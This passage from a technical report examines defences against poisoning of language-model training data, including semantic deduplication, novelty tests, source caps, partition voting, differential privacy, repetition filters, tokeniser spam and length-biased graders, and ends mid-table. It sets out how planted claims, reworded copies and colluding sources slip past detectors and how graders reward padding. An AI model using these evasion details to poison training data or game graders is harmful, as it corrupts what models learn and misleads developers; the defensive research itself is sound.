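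Computing an embedding for every document is the most demanding step. NVIDIA includes the method in its data-processing tools, but this version needs graphics processors. Lighter tools exist for small collections. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that one, SemHash, processed 1.8 million short records in 83 seconds on an ordinary processor. The benefit may depend on how messy the text is. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers had tested SemDeDup and D4 only on Common Crawl text, which is noisy, and hadn't shown that they help with cleaner data.

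None of these projects aimed to stop poisoning, and Abbas and colleagues state that their method doesn't address misleading data. Their method would also miss the planted comments described earlier. In *ManufactuBERT*, the embedding of a long document is the average of the embeddings of its parts, so a 38-word comment under a 1,000-word article would barely change it. A defender would have to embed each paragraph or comment separately, which would require many more embeddings.

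### How it merges independent reports

The more serious problem is that two journalists who separately cover the same event write articles with similar meanings. Metales and colleagues used several embedding models to measure how similar an original article was to rewrites of it and to independent reports of the same event. The median cosine similarity was 0.89 to 0.98 for rewrites and 0.84 to 0.94 for independent reports, depending on the model. Any similarity threshold low enough to catch most rewrites would also merge many independent reports.

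Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs of web documents that a simple similarity threshold would have merged. Even at a similarity of 0.99 or above, it judged that 37.5% of the pairs were not duplicates. The figure rose to 54.5% at 0.95 to 0.96 and 85% at 0.90 to 0.92. Technical pages were especially at risk of being wrongly merged because they share so much vocabulary.

To reduce these errors, the team replaced the single threshold with a vote. Each similar neighbour adds between 2 and 8 points to a document's score, with more points for closer matches. The pipeline removes the document only if its total passes 10, so one neighbour is never enough. This lowered the error rate to 28% in the highest band and 44% in the lowest. The lowest error rate in any band was still 21.9%. If that rate applied to all 1.55 billion documents removed at this stage, about 340 million of them would have been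 distinct.

Another drawback of voting, for a defender, is that the best-supported claims can collect the most votes for removal, because an important event produces many independent reports that are similar to one another.

Merging independent reports can leave a corpus more exposed to a planted claim. In the bridge example, if semantic deduplication merges the nine documents that give 1913 but not the one that gives 1931, the best predicted probability of 1931 rises from 10% to 50%. If it merges all ten, the remaining date depends on which document it keeps. By default, SemDeDup keeps the document furthest from the centre of the cluster, which might well be the one that gives 1931. Abbas and colleagues found that this choice hardly affected the accuracy of image models, but they weren't testing for false claims. A pipeline can use a different rule. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform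 for Physical AI* (2025) describes keeping the highest-resolution copy of each video, and a text pipeline could similarly keep the copy from the most trusted source.

### Why a threshold doesn't transfer to a larger corpus

A similarity threshold chosen on a small sample will remove a larger share of the full corpus than of the sample, because each document has more potential neighbours. If embeddings were spread evenly over d dimensions, the average gap between a document and its nearest neighbour (1 minus their cosine similarity) would shrink in proportion to N^(−2/d), where N is the number of documents. Kazdan and colleagues found that the gap shrank much faster than this in very large samples, and that the share of documents with a neighbour above any fixed threshold rose. A developer should therefore check a threshold's error rate on neighbours found in the full corpus.

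The same measurements give a rough estimate of how much repetition a corpus contains, without a decision on every pair. Let M be the average similarity between each document in a sample and its nearest neighbour, m₀ the average expected if the sample had no duplicates, and m₊ the typical similarity of two true duplicates. The share of documents with a duplicate in the sample is then about:

q = (M − m₀) / (m₊ − m₀)

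From this, Kazdan and colleagues estimate the effective number of distinct texts the sample was drawn from:

K = (N − 1) / (−ln(1 − q))

Suppose a sample of a million documents has M = 0.75, with m₀ = 0.70 and m₊ = 0.95. Then q is 0.2 and K is about 4.5 million. A much lower K for the next crawl would mean that it contains more repetition. The team validated the method only on exact repeats, and using it on reworded copies would require measuring m₊ from known examples. A campaign of a few hundred pages would be far too small to change K noticeably.

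### Counting new names and numbers

Metales and colleagues developed a test aimed at the difference between a rewrite and an independent report. A rewrite usually keeps the original's names, dates and figures, whereas a second journalist tends to find another witness or another number. The test needs two articles on a similar subject and the order in which they appeared:

1. Remove boilerplate and take the first 2,500 characters of each article.
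2. List the named people, places, organisations, dates, amounts and quotations in each, counting each item once.
3. Divide the number of items that appear only in the later article by the total number of items in the later article.
4. If the result, called the novelty, is below 0.4, treat the later article as a copy.

A first report might read, "On Tuesday, Ana Ruiz announced that the Delmar Bridge in Port Ellis will close for 6 weeks for repairs costing $4 million." It contains six items. The table shows three invented articles that might follow.

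| Later article | Items already in the first report | New items | Novelty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine rewrite that adds a detour along Oak Street | All six | Oak Street | 1/7 = 0.14 | Copy |
| A separate investigation into why the bridge is closing | Delmar Bridge, Port Ellis, 6 weeks | Tom Hale, 14 beams, March | 3/6 = 0.50 | Separate |
| A local paper's story based on the first report, with a shopkeeper's reaction | Delmar Bridge, Port Ellis, 6 weeks | Lena Cho, 9,000 cars, Friday | 3/6 = 0.50 | Separate |

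The last result is wrong, because all the local paper's information about the closure comes from the first report. Missing a shared source is also the test's main weakness on real articles. Two of the researchers labelled pairs of articles about the same event and agreed that 100 pairs were independent and 63 came from the same source. The test wrongly classed one of the independent pairs as same-source, but it identified only 17% of the same-source pairs, because journalists who rework an agency story usually add details of their own.

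The test did much better on machine rewrites. The AUC is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen rewrite as more copy-like than a randomly chosen independent report. It was 0.98 for rewrites by phi4 and Llama 3.2 and 0.99 for those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. At the threshold of 0.4, the test caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites. When phi4 added invented names, numbers and quotations to its rewrites, the share it caught fell from 91% to 74%.

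Simpler measures came close to the novelty test in overall ranking. TF-IDF, an old method that compares word counts and gives rare words more weight, also had an AUC of 0.98 on phi4's rewrites, and the best embedding model had 0.97. The difference was larger when the researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of a comparison set of other articles. The novelty test then caught 91% of the rewrites, TF-IDF 64% and the embedding models 46% to 75%. For the journalists' own reworkings, shared five-word sequences worked best, with an AUC of 0.90, because some of those articles still contained long passages from the source. A defender would therefore need one test for reworded text and another for copied passages.

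The novelty test also can't distinguish "the minister confirmed" from "the minister denied", since the names are the same. It counts any article with no names, dates or figures as a copy, which makes it a poor fit for short web comments. If a comment's only named items are two car brands, every honest comparison of those brands would look like a copy of it. The test also requires knowing which text came first, and web pages often have no reliable date. The largest evaluation so far involved about 15,000 articles, so the test's error rate on a full web corpus is unknown.

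### Showing a judge one report per chain

Finding copies helps only if the pipeline then gives them less weight. Metales and colleagues tested this with a model that kept learning from a stream of news. A second language model, the judge, read the reports of each claim and decided whether the learner should train on it. The judge received either every report or only the earliest from each detected copy chain.

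In the most realistic version, the researchers inserted true and false claims into real news articles and ran the MinHash detector and the novelty test. The table shows the share of claims each judge accepted.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, spread by reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, spread by machine rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
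| False, spread by rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, spread by two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

With phi4 as the judge, the share of rewritten lies about invented people that the model learned fell from 93% to 26%.

The first row overstates the benefit, because the researchers had used the same MinHash detector to find those reprints. In an earlier simulation that assumed the detector would catch 92% of copies, phi4 still accepted 33% of the copied lies. The results for rewrites don't have this problem, but they all came from 20 groups of ten rewrites by a single model.

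Filtering out copies lowered the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by 2.4 percentage points and the share that Llama accepted by 10 points, since repetition had also led Llama to accept true claims. Even when given every report, phi4 rejected about half of the true claims, a much larger loss than filtering caused and one that few developers would accept in pretraining. Running a judge on every claim in a corpus of trillions of tokens would also be very expensive, and this experiment used only 671 claims at a time.

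Counting reports without the judge worked badly in the simulation. A rule that required three reports accepted every copied lie and only a quarter of the true claims. A rule that required two separate chains accepted 57% of the copied lies, because a single missed copy looks like a second source. With ten copies and a 92% chance of catching each one, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. With 50 copies, it would be 98%.

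That calculation assumes that the detector misses copies independently. When the researchers generated groups of ten rewrites, the misses were concentrated in a few groups. The novelty test missed at least one copy in 15% of the groups, compared with the 46% expected if misses at the same rate were independent. Some articles seem to be harder to recognise in any wording. This concentration of misses helps the defender overall but leaves those articles poorly protected.

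### Sources that agree without copying

None of these methods detects colluding sources, which agree on a false claim and then write about it separately. As the table shows, removing copies made almost no difference to colluding sources. Metales and colleagues suggest looking at evidence outside the text, such as who owns each outlet, how close together the reports appeared, and whether they contain the same mistakes.

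A filter can also look for whatever the attacker has to repeat. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TraceGuard* that a small set of poisoned examples can change a model only if the examples reinforce one another, which tends to leave a pattern in the data. Their filter ranks examples by several signs of this pattern, including how often any short phrase in an example appears across the corpus, and removes those that rank highly on more than one sign. Across 19 attacks on models that combine images and text, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones.

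Several of the signs the method looks for depend on comparing an image with its caption, so it would have to be redesigned for text alone. It also missed some attacks designed to avoid it, and removed clean data from corpora that contained no poison. At a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, a filter on Olmo 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated web documents would discard more than 500 million clean ones. Many sites also state true facts in the same words, so repetition alone doesn't prove that sites colluded.

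### Caps on a domain or owner

A cap limits how much text from one source goes into a corpus, whether or not the texts resemble one another. It therefore works equally well on exact copies, rewrites and new articles that make the same claim.

The strength of a cap on documents per source depends on how the developer defines a source. Suppose the nine correct documents about the bridge come from nine unrelated sites and one attacker publishes 100 documents giving 1931. If all 100 are on one site, a cap of five documents per site lowers the best prediction for 1931 from 92% to 5/14, or 36%. If the attacker spreads them over 100 sites, that cap has no effect, but a cap of five per owner would still lower the prediction to 36%.

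The Pravda network used 182 domains and subdomains, so a cap on each address would let in up to 182 times as much text as a single cap of the same size on the whole network. But private registration hides the owners of many domains, and a shared server is weak evidence of common ownership, because hosting companies put unrelated customers on the same machines. Comments that an attacker plants on other people's pages also count towards the host site's cap, not the attacker's.

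Capping how much text each owner can contribute takes almost no computing power, but it can discard a lot of good text. Large reference sites and archives have far more useful pages than a small blog, and a blogging service may host millions of independent writers under one domain. A developer can exempt reviewed sites and treat each blog as its own source. Crawlers already limit how many pages they take from a site, mostly to control load and coverage. The limits in Olmo 3 and FineWeb2 described in the previous section apply to individual documents or groups of copies, not to owners. The effect of an owner cap on poisoning appears to be untested at scale.

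### Weighting by provenance

Provenance weighting gives each text a weight based on where it came from. A simple version assigns each original source a weight and divides it equally among the texts derived from it. If 40 newspapers run one agency story, each version gets 1/40 of the agency's weight. An independent investigation keeps its full weight, even if its text looks similar.

Weighting whole collections of text differently is a coarse way to limit the influence of one source, and it has been standard for years. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 was trained on its Wikipedia text about 3.4 times and on its Common Crawl text less than once on average. This weighting favours trusted collections, but it doesn't identify which pages within Common Crawl share an origin.

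The finer version needs records that most web text lacks. Metales and colleagues automatically selected 167 pairs of articles as possible reports of the same event, and only 5% of the pairs carried the same agency or press-release credit. They read 40 of the pairs and found that 7, or about 18%, came from the same source. The sample is small, but it suggests that credits would reveal only a minority of shared origins. Deduplication can hide more of these origins by deleting repeated credit lines, so a pipeline should record those lines first.

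Collecting and maintaining the records takes most of the effort, since applying a weight during training is easy. Weighting could also favour established outlets, whose mistakes would then count for more. No large developer has published a test of weights based on each text's original source.

### Voting among separately trained models

Caps and weights reduce an attacker's influence but don't guarantee a result. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) describes a method that provides a guarantee. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and has the models vote on every answer. A planted document enters only one part, so it can change only one model's vote.

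Suppose 50 models vote, with 38 for one answer and 12 for another. Each poisoned model could switch one vote from the first answer to the second. Twelve poisoned models would leave the result at 26 to 24, and a thirteenth would produce a tie. The first answer therefore survives any 12 planted documents, whatever they contain. In general, if the leading answer has A votes and the runner-up has B, the leading answer is safe as long as fewer than (A − B)/2 models are poisoned.

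The method assigns each document to a part of the training data by hashing its content, so a thousand exact copies all go to the same model and count as one planted document under the guarantee. Reworded copies have different hashes, so a thousand of them would spread across all 50 models and void the guarantee. Assigning documents by owner instead would keep one attacker's texts together, but only if the developer knew who owned them.

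The method becomes much less practical as the number of documents it must withstand grows. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 reworded documents, the number in the backdoor experiment, would take at least 501 models that all agreed. Each would train on only about 12 billion of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, so each would be weak, and all 501 would have to run for every answer. For generated text, the models would have to vote on each token, and the guarantee would have to hold for every token in the answer. Levine and Feizi tested the method on image classifiers, and no large developer has reported using it to pretrain a language model.

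### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can change the model. Its main purpose is to protect personal information, but the same limit applies to a planted text. If two corpora differ by one record, the probability of any training outcome can differ by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. Practical versions allow a small probability, δ, that the limit doesn't hold.

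The guarantee weakens with every copy. Adding one copy can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to e^ε, adding a second can multiply it by e^ε again, and so on. For k copies, the limit is:

e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε)

The effective value rises from ε to kε. Ignoring δ, the table shows the highest probability the guarantee allows for a harmful outcome that would have a 1% chance without the planted text.

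| Copies | ε = 0.1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 55% |
| 10 | 2.7% | No limit |
| 50 | No limit | No limit |

"No limit" means the formula gives more than 100%. These are worst cases, and the real effect of the copies could be much smaller. The allowance for δ also grows with the number of copies, faster than k.

This happens because the usual training method caps the length of each record's gradient, then adds random noise to the total. One record's effect is small compared with the noise, but 100 copies can have 100 times the effect while the noise stays the same.

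Differential privacy has been used in pretraining, though at a modest scale. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights trained with differential privacy from the start. The guarantee had an ε of 2 and covered each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google described the performance of such models as comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier, which is a large loss of performance for a developer whose only concern is poisoning. Google also noted that the model can still learn a fact that appears in many sequences. A useful model needs this ability, but it also means that repeating a claim across many sequences can still amplify its influence.

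A developer can strengthen the protection by treating all the text from one owner as a single record. A single ε would then cover a thousand copies from that owner. This requires more noise or a strict limit on each owner's text, and again depends on knowing who owns each text. An attacker who appears to be k separate owners would still weaken the guarantee to kε.

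## Filtering pages padded with redundant text

Comparing documents with each other won't find padding inside a single page, and capping how much each owner contributes only limits how many padded pages enter the dataset. Padding also affects training differently from copies on separate pages, because the earlier wording on a page can be in the model's context when it predicts the later wording.

### Why a repeat on the same page teaches less

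Training uses an error signal at each token, which for the token that actually came next is 1 minus the probability the model gave it. Suppose a page contains the false claim "The bridge opened in 1931", and the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.05. The error is 0.95, so training pushes the model strongly towards that year. If the page then repeats the sentence, the model can copy the year from a few lines above and might give it a probability of 0.95. The error is then 0.05, which is 19 times smaller.

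With the weights held fixed, ten mentions on separate pages produce a total error of 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, while ten on one page produce 0.95 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.4, about as much as one and a half separate mentions. An attacker's share of the training tokens therefore overstates the influence of a heavily padded page.

These probabilities are illustrative, but real models behave similarly. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that repeating the sentence "Answer is A" in a prompt raised the probability of "A" from 0.03 to almost 1. The probability rises gradually, so the first few repeats produce more error than the later ones. Rewording may not restore much of the signal either, since the model can copy the year into a new sentence. But if a developer splits a very long page across two training sequences, the model can't see the first part while predicting the second,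 so the claim's first appearance in the second part produces a large error again.

The little that a model learns from the repeats may be mostly how to copy. In experiments with labelled images, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) found that repeating items within a sequence made models better at using the sequence and worse at storing labels in their weights. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) found that this repetition slowed that storage early in training but made no difference by the end.

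Repetition within a page can also speed up learning. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, trained small models on an artificial task in which only one item in a sequence mattered. The models made almost no progress at first, then improved suddenly. In the simplest version, doubling the number of times the relevant item appeared halved the time before this improvement. Learning which item to attend to is different from learning a claim, but the result means that later repeats aren't always wasted.

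No published study appears to have padded pretraining pages with restatements of a claim and measured the effect on the model's answers about that claim. A good test would hold the number of planted tokens fixed and compare restatements on one page with the same restatements spread over many pages.

### Looping and other harm

Training on padding takes as much compute per token as training on useful text, even if padding is a poor way to teach a model a claim. Padding can also place a product name beside popular search terms, or cause a filter to misclassify a thin page as substantial. The best-studied harm is looping, in which a model gets stuck repeating a phrase.

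In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) sorted the texts in each of five datasets by how often two-word phrases recurred within them, divided each dataset into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, and the repetition rate in their output was more than ten times the rate in the data. The team also randomly stopped models from attending to repeated phrases during training, which substantially reduced repetition in the output. This is better evidence than the correlation that repetitive data causes repetitive output.

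Fine-tuning data mattered too. The table shows the share of two-word phrases that were repeats, for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights.

| Fine-tuning data | Repeats in the data | Repeats in the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia text | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 10.3% | 54.1% |

The datasets differ in other ways, so repetition may not explain the whole gap. These models also generated text by always taking the most probable next token, which encourages loops.

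Looping became rarer as models and instruction data improved, but according to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), it returned with reasoning models, whose training examples often go back over earlier steps. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes how researchers still disagree about whether the main cause is repetition in the data or the copying circuits inside the network. The review also cites evidence that a model needs some repeated word pairs in its training text to develop those circuits, so removing all repetition would be a mistake.

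### Limits on repeated lines and phrases

The standard filters against repetition come from Gopher, a language model that DeepMind described in 2021. They measure how much of a page consists of repeated lines, paragraphs or short phrases, and reject the page if any measure exceeds its limit. Recent pipelines still use them. *FLUX* (2026) lists 13 such measures, with the same phrase limits that *DeGenTWeb* (2026) gives for the Dolma corpus. Other developers have changed the limits considerably, as in *The German Commons* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed German text.

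| Share of a page's characters in... | Gopher limit | German Commons limit |
|---|---|---|
| The most common two-word phrase | 20% | 7% |
| The most common four-word phrase | 16% | 13% |
| Repeated five-word phrases | 15% | 39% |
| Repeated ten-word phrases | 10% | 37% |

The German corpus is stricter about one dominant phrase and much more lenient about repeated passages. Limits need adjusting for each language because words differ in length. Penedo and colleagues set theirs for FineWeb2 from statistics on each language's Wikipedia and web text. *KORMo* (2025), a Korean model, used a simpler rule that dropped any web page in which repeated runs of 8 to 10 words exceeded 20%, to avoid teaching the model to repeat itself.

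How much these filters remove depends on where they come in the pipeline. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that the Gopher repetition rules removed 54.7% of tokens from raw Common Crawl text. The pipeline in *Blu-WERP* (2025) removes spam and boilerplate first, and its limits on the most common phrases then removed only 0.3%.

### Two filters on a stuffed paragraph

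Consider a paragraph written for search engines: "Cheap bridge tours start here. Book cheap bridge tours today. Our cheap bridge tours are the best cheap bridge tours in town." It has 101 letters. The phrase "cheap bridge tours" has 16 and appears four times, so it accounts for 64 of them, or 63%. The Gopher limit for the most common three-word phrase is 18%, so the paragraph fails easily. It would pass the limit on repeated five-word phrases, because it has none. (A complete page this short would fail anyway, since the Gopher rules require at least 50 words.)

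A compression test checks for the same problem without fixing the length of the phrase. Compression programs replace repeated text with a short pointer to its earlier appearance, so repetitive text shrinks more. The paragraph has 125 characters, including spaces and punctuation. If a simple program ignores capitals and replaces each of the three later appearances of the 18-character phrase with a 3-character pointer, 80 characters remain, giving a compression ratio of 80/125, or 64%. Real programs give different figures, so a developer has to set the limit using the same program the filter will use and texts of similar length.

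Both tests miss padding that restates a fact in different words. For example, these three sentences contain one fact: "The bridge opened in 1931. Traffic first crossed it that year. Before then nobody could drive over the span, because it was not yet open." No two-word phrase occurs twice, and the passage hardly compresses.

A whole-page average can also hide a stuffed section. If the paragraph about bridge tours appears below a genuine article with 4,700 letters, its phrase makes up only 1.3% of the page. Scoring each section separately would still catch it. The AI company Reflection used a related method for scanned documents, measuring compression over the later parts of each page as well as the whole page (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

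### Boilerplate and perplexity

Boilerplate removal deletes menus, cookie notices and other text that belongs to the website more than to the page. The C4 corpus did this partly by dropping every line without closing punctuation. Dolma went further and rejected any page that lost more than half its lines to this rule. *DeGenTWeb* found that this rejected many valid pages, so it deleted the lines but kept the pages, and then measured repetition. Measuring repetition first could make a good article fail because its menu appears twice.

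Perplexity is a poor test for padding because repetition lowers it. Suppose a page consists of one sentence written ten times, and a language model gives each token a probability of 0.05 the first time and 0.95 in the nine repeats. The perplexity is 20 for the first appearance but about 1.4 for the whole page. With such a model, a filter that removes only high-perplexity text, such as the one in *Primus* (2025), a collection of cybersecurity data, would be more likely to keep a page if it were repetitive.

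Primus uses a simpler model, which predicts each word from the four before it. The model doesn't use any earlier text, so it gives every repeat of a sentence the same score, apart from the first few words, and repetition neither raises nor lowers the page's score.

A filter that also sets a lower limit on perplexity could catch text that is too predictable. *SynthCoder* (2025) discarded the 5% of its code-completion examples with the lowest perplexity and the 5% with the highest. On web pages, a lower limit could also remove standard legal text and well-known quotations.

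### Whether padding raises a quality score

Quality classifiers give higher scores to text that resembles highly rated text, so they might penalise obvious repetition. Li and colleagues used a model to label examples for CuraWeb's classifier, and instructed it to give the lowest writing score to text dominated by serious faults, including repetitive content. But there seems to be no published test of whether adding redundant text to a page raises or lowers its score.

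In the closest test, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026), a language model rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. Three classifiers scored both versions from 0 to 5, and the average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. With a typical cut-off of 3, roughly 5% to 7% of the rewritten pages passed even though the originals had scored 2 or lower.

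Part of the problem came from the labels used to train the classifiers. Human annotators scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than a language model following the same instructions. These pages were chosen partly because rewriting had changed their scores a lot.

The three classifiers can read only 512 tokens at a time. Unless a pipeline splits longer pages and scores each piece, a page with a good opening could pass the filter no matter how much padding follows.

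Other evidence suggests classifiers respond to form. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the widely used DCLM classifier ranked every sample from two standard sets of test questions in its top 5%. Reflection tested DCLM and another popular classifier, FineWeb-Edu, on a small set of pages chosen to expose specific mistakes. Their AUCs were 0.65 and 0.52, compared with 0.91 for Reflection's own classifier, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that these classifiers help mainly by removing bad text, so a high score is weak evidence that a page says anything useful.

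### Poems, tables and code

Useful text can be repetitive too. If a song has five four-line verses that all end in the same two-line refrain, eight of its 20 lines repeat earlier ones. That is 40%, above the Gopher limit of 30% for duplicate lines. A rule that deletes lines without closing punctuation would also remove many lines of poetry and most table rows. C4 rejected any page containing a curly bracket, which removed a lot of computer code.

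Reflection measured how much technical text the usual general-purpose filters would remove. It had sorted its web data by subject before filtering and written separate rules for each subject. When it tested the general-purpose filters on the mathematics, code and science pages it had kept, they would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each group. This came to about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of all the distinct text in the training mix. These filters include more than repetition limits, so the figures don't show how much the limits alone would remove.

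To choose rules, Reflection had a language model score a sample of pages for quality, then compared candidates by their efficiency:

efficiency = rise in average quality / share of tokens removed

Removing pages at random has an expected efficiency of zero. Before adopting each promising rule, staff also read examples of what it would remove and keep. Reading such examples is how a defender would discover that a rule against padding was deleting songs.

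A filter can make fewer mistakes if it adjusts to the type of text. Reflection's detector for scanned pages combines measures of compression, repeated phrases and repeated table rows, and weights them differently for tables and ordinary prose. It found 92% of repetitive pages, including 99.3% of severe cases, and wrongly flagged only 0.06% of clean ones. However, it was built to catch loops produced by text-recognition software, so its accuracy on web spam is unknown.

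Some evidence suggests that large models don't need these filters for general performance. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a sample of 670 million Common Crawl tokens and on five filtered versions of it. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million weights did best when they learned from the unfiltered sample. The version with only the repetition filter was not among the two best at any level of compute.

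Mohri and colleagues found that large models coped well with added junk, but the junk was random strings and shuffled words, so the result doesn't justify accepting poisoned text. They expect that enough copies of a false statement would teach a model the wrong fact. They also estimate that, for a full-sized corpus, skipping filters would work better than filtering only at about 2,000 times the compute of the largest pretraining runs known in 2025.

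### Spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

Padding has more influence on a tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. Developers usually build its vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. A phrase that appears often enough becomes a single token. Because the merges depend only on how often pairs occur, the twentieth repeat on a page affects the vocabulary as much as the first.

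In 2024 Tianle Cai, a doctoral student at Princeton, drew attention to spam phrases in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a panel of experts classify every Chinese token of more than two characters in that vocabulary. The panel judged 773 of them, or 46.6%, to be polluted, including 459 related to online gambling and 219 to pornography. GPT-4's older vocabulary had no polluted tokens. The Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek had 48 (1% of Qwen's long Chinese tokens) and 17 (0.2% of DeepSeek's).

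In one example from mC4, a public multilingual corpus, a page is mostly an ordinary news article but repeats one gambling phrase 67 times in text at the top and bottom. This has the same effect on a tokeniser's counts for the phrase as 67 pages that each use it once. Removing only the stuffed sections would keep the article, which would be lost if a filter rejected the whole page.

The polluted tokens also caused errors. GPT-4o correctly explained 88% of normal Chinese tokens but only 44% of polluted ones. When asked to repeat polluted tokens, it succeeded 54% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the phrases were common in pretraining but absent from later training. OpenAI kept the same vocabulary for later models, including GPT-5.

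The researchers also used the vocabulary to estimate how much spam was in the training data. Byte-pair encoding adds common tokens first, so a token's position in the vocabulary indicates roughly how often it appeared. They measured this relationship on public corpora and tested it on mC4, where they estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted. The actual share was 2.14%.

For GPT-4o, the researchers studied the name of a Japanese adult-film performer, which is token number 185,946. They estimated that pages related to the performer made up about 0.5% of the data. When they added such pages to a public corpus at that rate and built a new tokeniser, the name became token number 181,497, close to its position in GPT-4o. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the estimate. The paper also describes it in one place as a share of all training data and in another as a share of the Chinese part,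 which would be a much smaller amount. A developer may also build a tokeniser from a different sample than it uses to train the model.

Nothing suggests that the spammers were targeting language models. Before training starts, defenders can easily check for similar spam by having native speakers read the longest tokens in each language. If they find a spam phrase, the cleaning failed, but there is still time to fix it.

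### Padded answers in post-training

Post-training can reward padding directly, because the people or models that grade answers may mistake length for quality. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did 8.7% of the time. All three judges are now obsolete, but the test is easy to repeat on newer models.

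Later work found that the problem persisted. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, compared pairs of answers that differed mainly in one surface feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. Models trained to predict human preferences chose the answer with more of the feature in over 60% of cases, and their choices conflicted with people's 39.4% of the time. Further training on examples that broke the link between these features and quality reduced that rate to 32.5%. These figures are averages over five features, so the results for length alone may differ.

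The training formula can encourage padding even when the grader doesn't reward it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues examined GRPO, a popular method of reinforcement learning that divides each answer's reward or penalty by its length. If two wrong answers each receive a penalty of 1, each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.0025 in a 400-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, it reinforces short ones more strongly. Liu and colleagues stopped dividing by length, which made wrong answers shorter without reducing accuracy.

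That correction doesn't help if the grader gives padded answers higher scores. A developer can check for this by adding a restatement to each answer in a sample and grading the answers again. If the scores rise, training on the grader's scores would teach the model to write more redundant text.

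## Testing a trained model for amplified content

Some planted text will get past any combination of filters, so a developer also has to test what the trained model learned. The tests below need access to the corpus and the model's probabilities, so an outsider who can only ask a chatbot questions can't run them.

### Counting suspect text in the corpus

The audit starts by counting how often a suspect claim appears in the corpus. An n-gram index makes this fast because it can find any run of tokens without reading the whole corpus. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index that covers a trillion tokens. It uses a suffix array, the sorted list described in the section on removing copies, and counts a phrase by finding only where its entries start and end. In that section's six-entry example, "the bridge" takes up entries 5 and 6, so its count is 2.

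Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, extended this index to all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train an OLMo 2 model, including its post-training data. The index is stored on 40 terabytes of solid-state disks, and the server needs only 256 gigabytes of memory. Given an answer, OLMoTrace finds phrases in it that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and shows documents that contain them. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. The tool helps an auditor who has a suspicious answer but no suspected source. It shows at most ten documents for each phrase, so the number shown doesn't measure how often the phrase appears in the training data. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the answer.

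An auditor should count how often the correct claim appears as well as the suspect one, since the ratio between them determines the best prediction. The counts should include repetition in the training mix, so if the mix repeats a page seven times, each claim on it counts seven times.

Counts based on wording miss many restatements of a claim. A search for "the bridge opened in 1931" doesn't find "the bridge, which opened in 1931" or a translation. Searching for pages that contain both the bridge's name and "1931" finds more, but some of those pages will be about other events. The auditor can correct for this by reading a random sample. If the search returns 2,000 pages and 30 of the 100 sampled pages make the claim, about 600 pages probably do. The count would still miss a page saying that the bridge opened two years after the 1929 crash.

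### Comparing paired statements

The next step is to test whether the model favours the suspect claim. In the brand experiment, Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two answers that were identical except for swapped names. A model can favour one name for reasons unrelated to poisoning, such as the name being more common. Even the clean models favoured the attacker's brand 51% to 57% of the time, so the right baseline is a clean model of the same size at the same stage of training, rather than 50%.

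The test works best before post-training. Post-training removed most of the shift in the largest model's score and hid the difference between small and large amounts of planted text. After post-training, the highest poison rate moved the score by 2.6 points, and one hundredth as much planted text moved it by 2.3 points.

Suppose an auditor tests a clean model and a suspect model on the same 20 pairs and gets these results.

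| | Suspect model prefers the planted name | Suspect model prefers the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model prefers the planted name | 10 | 1 |
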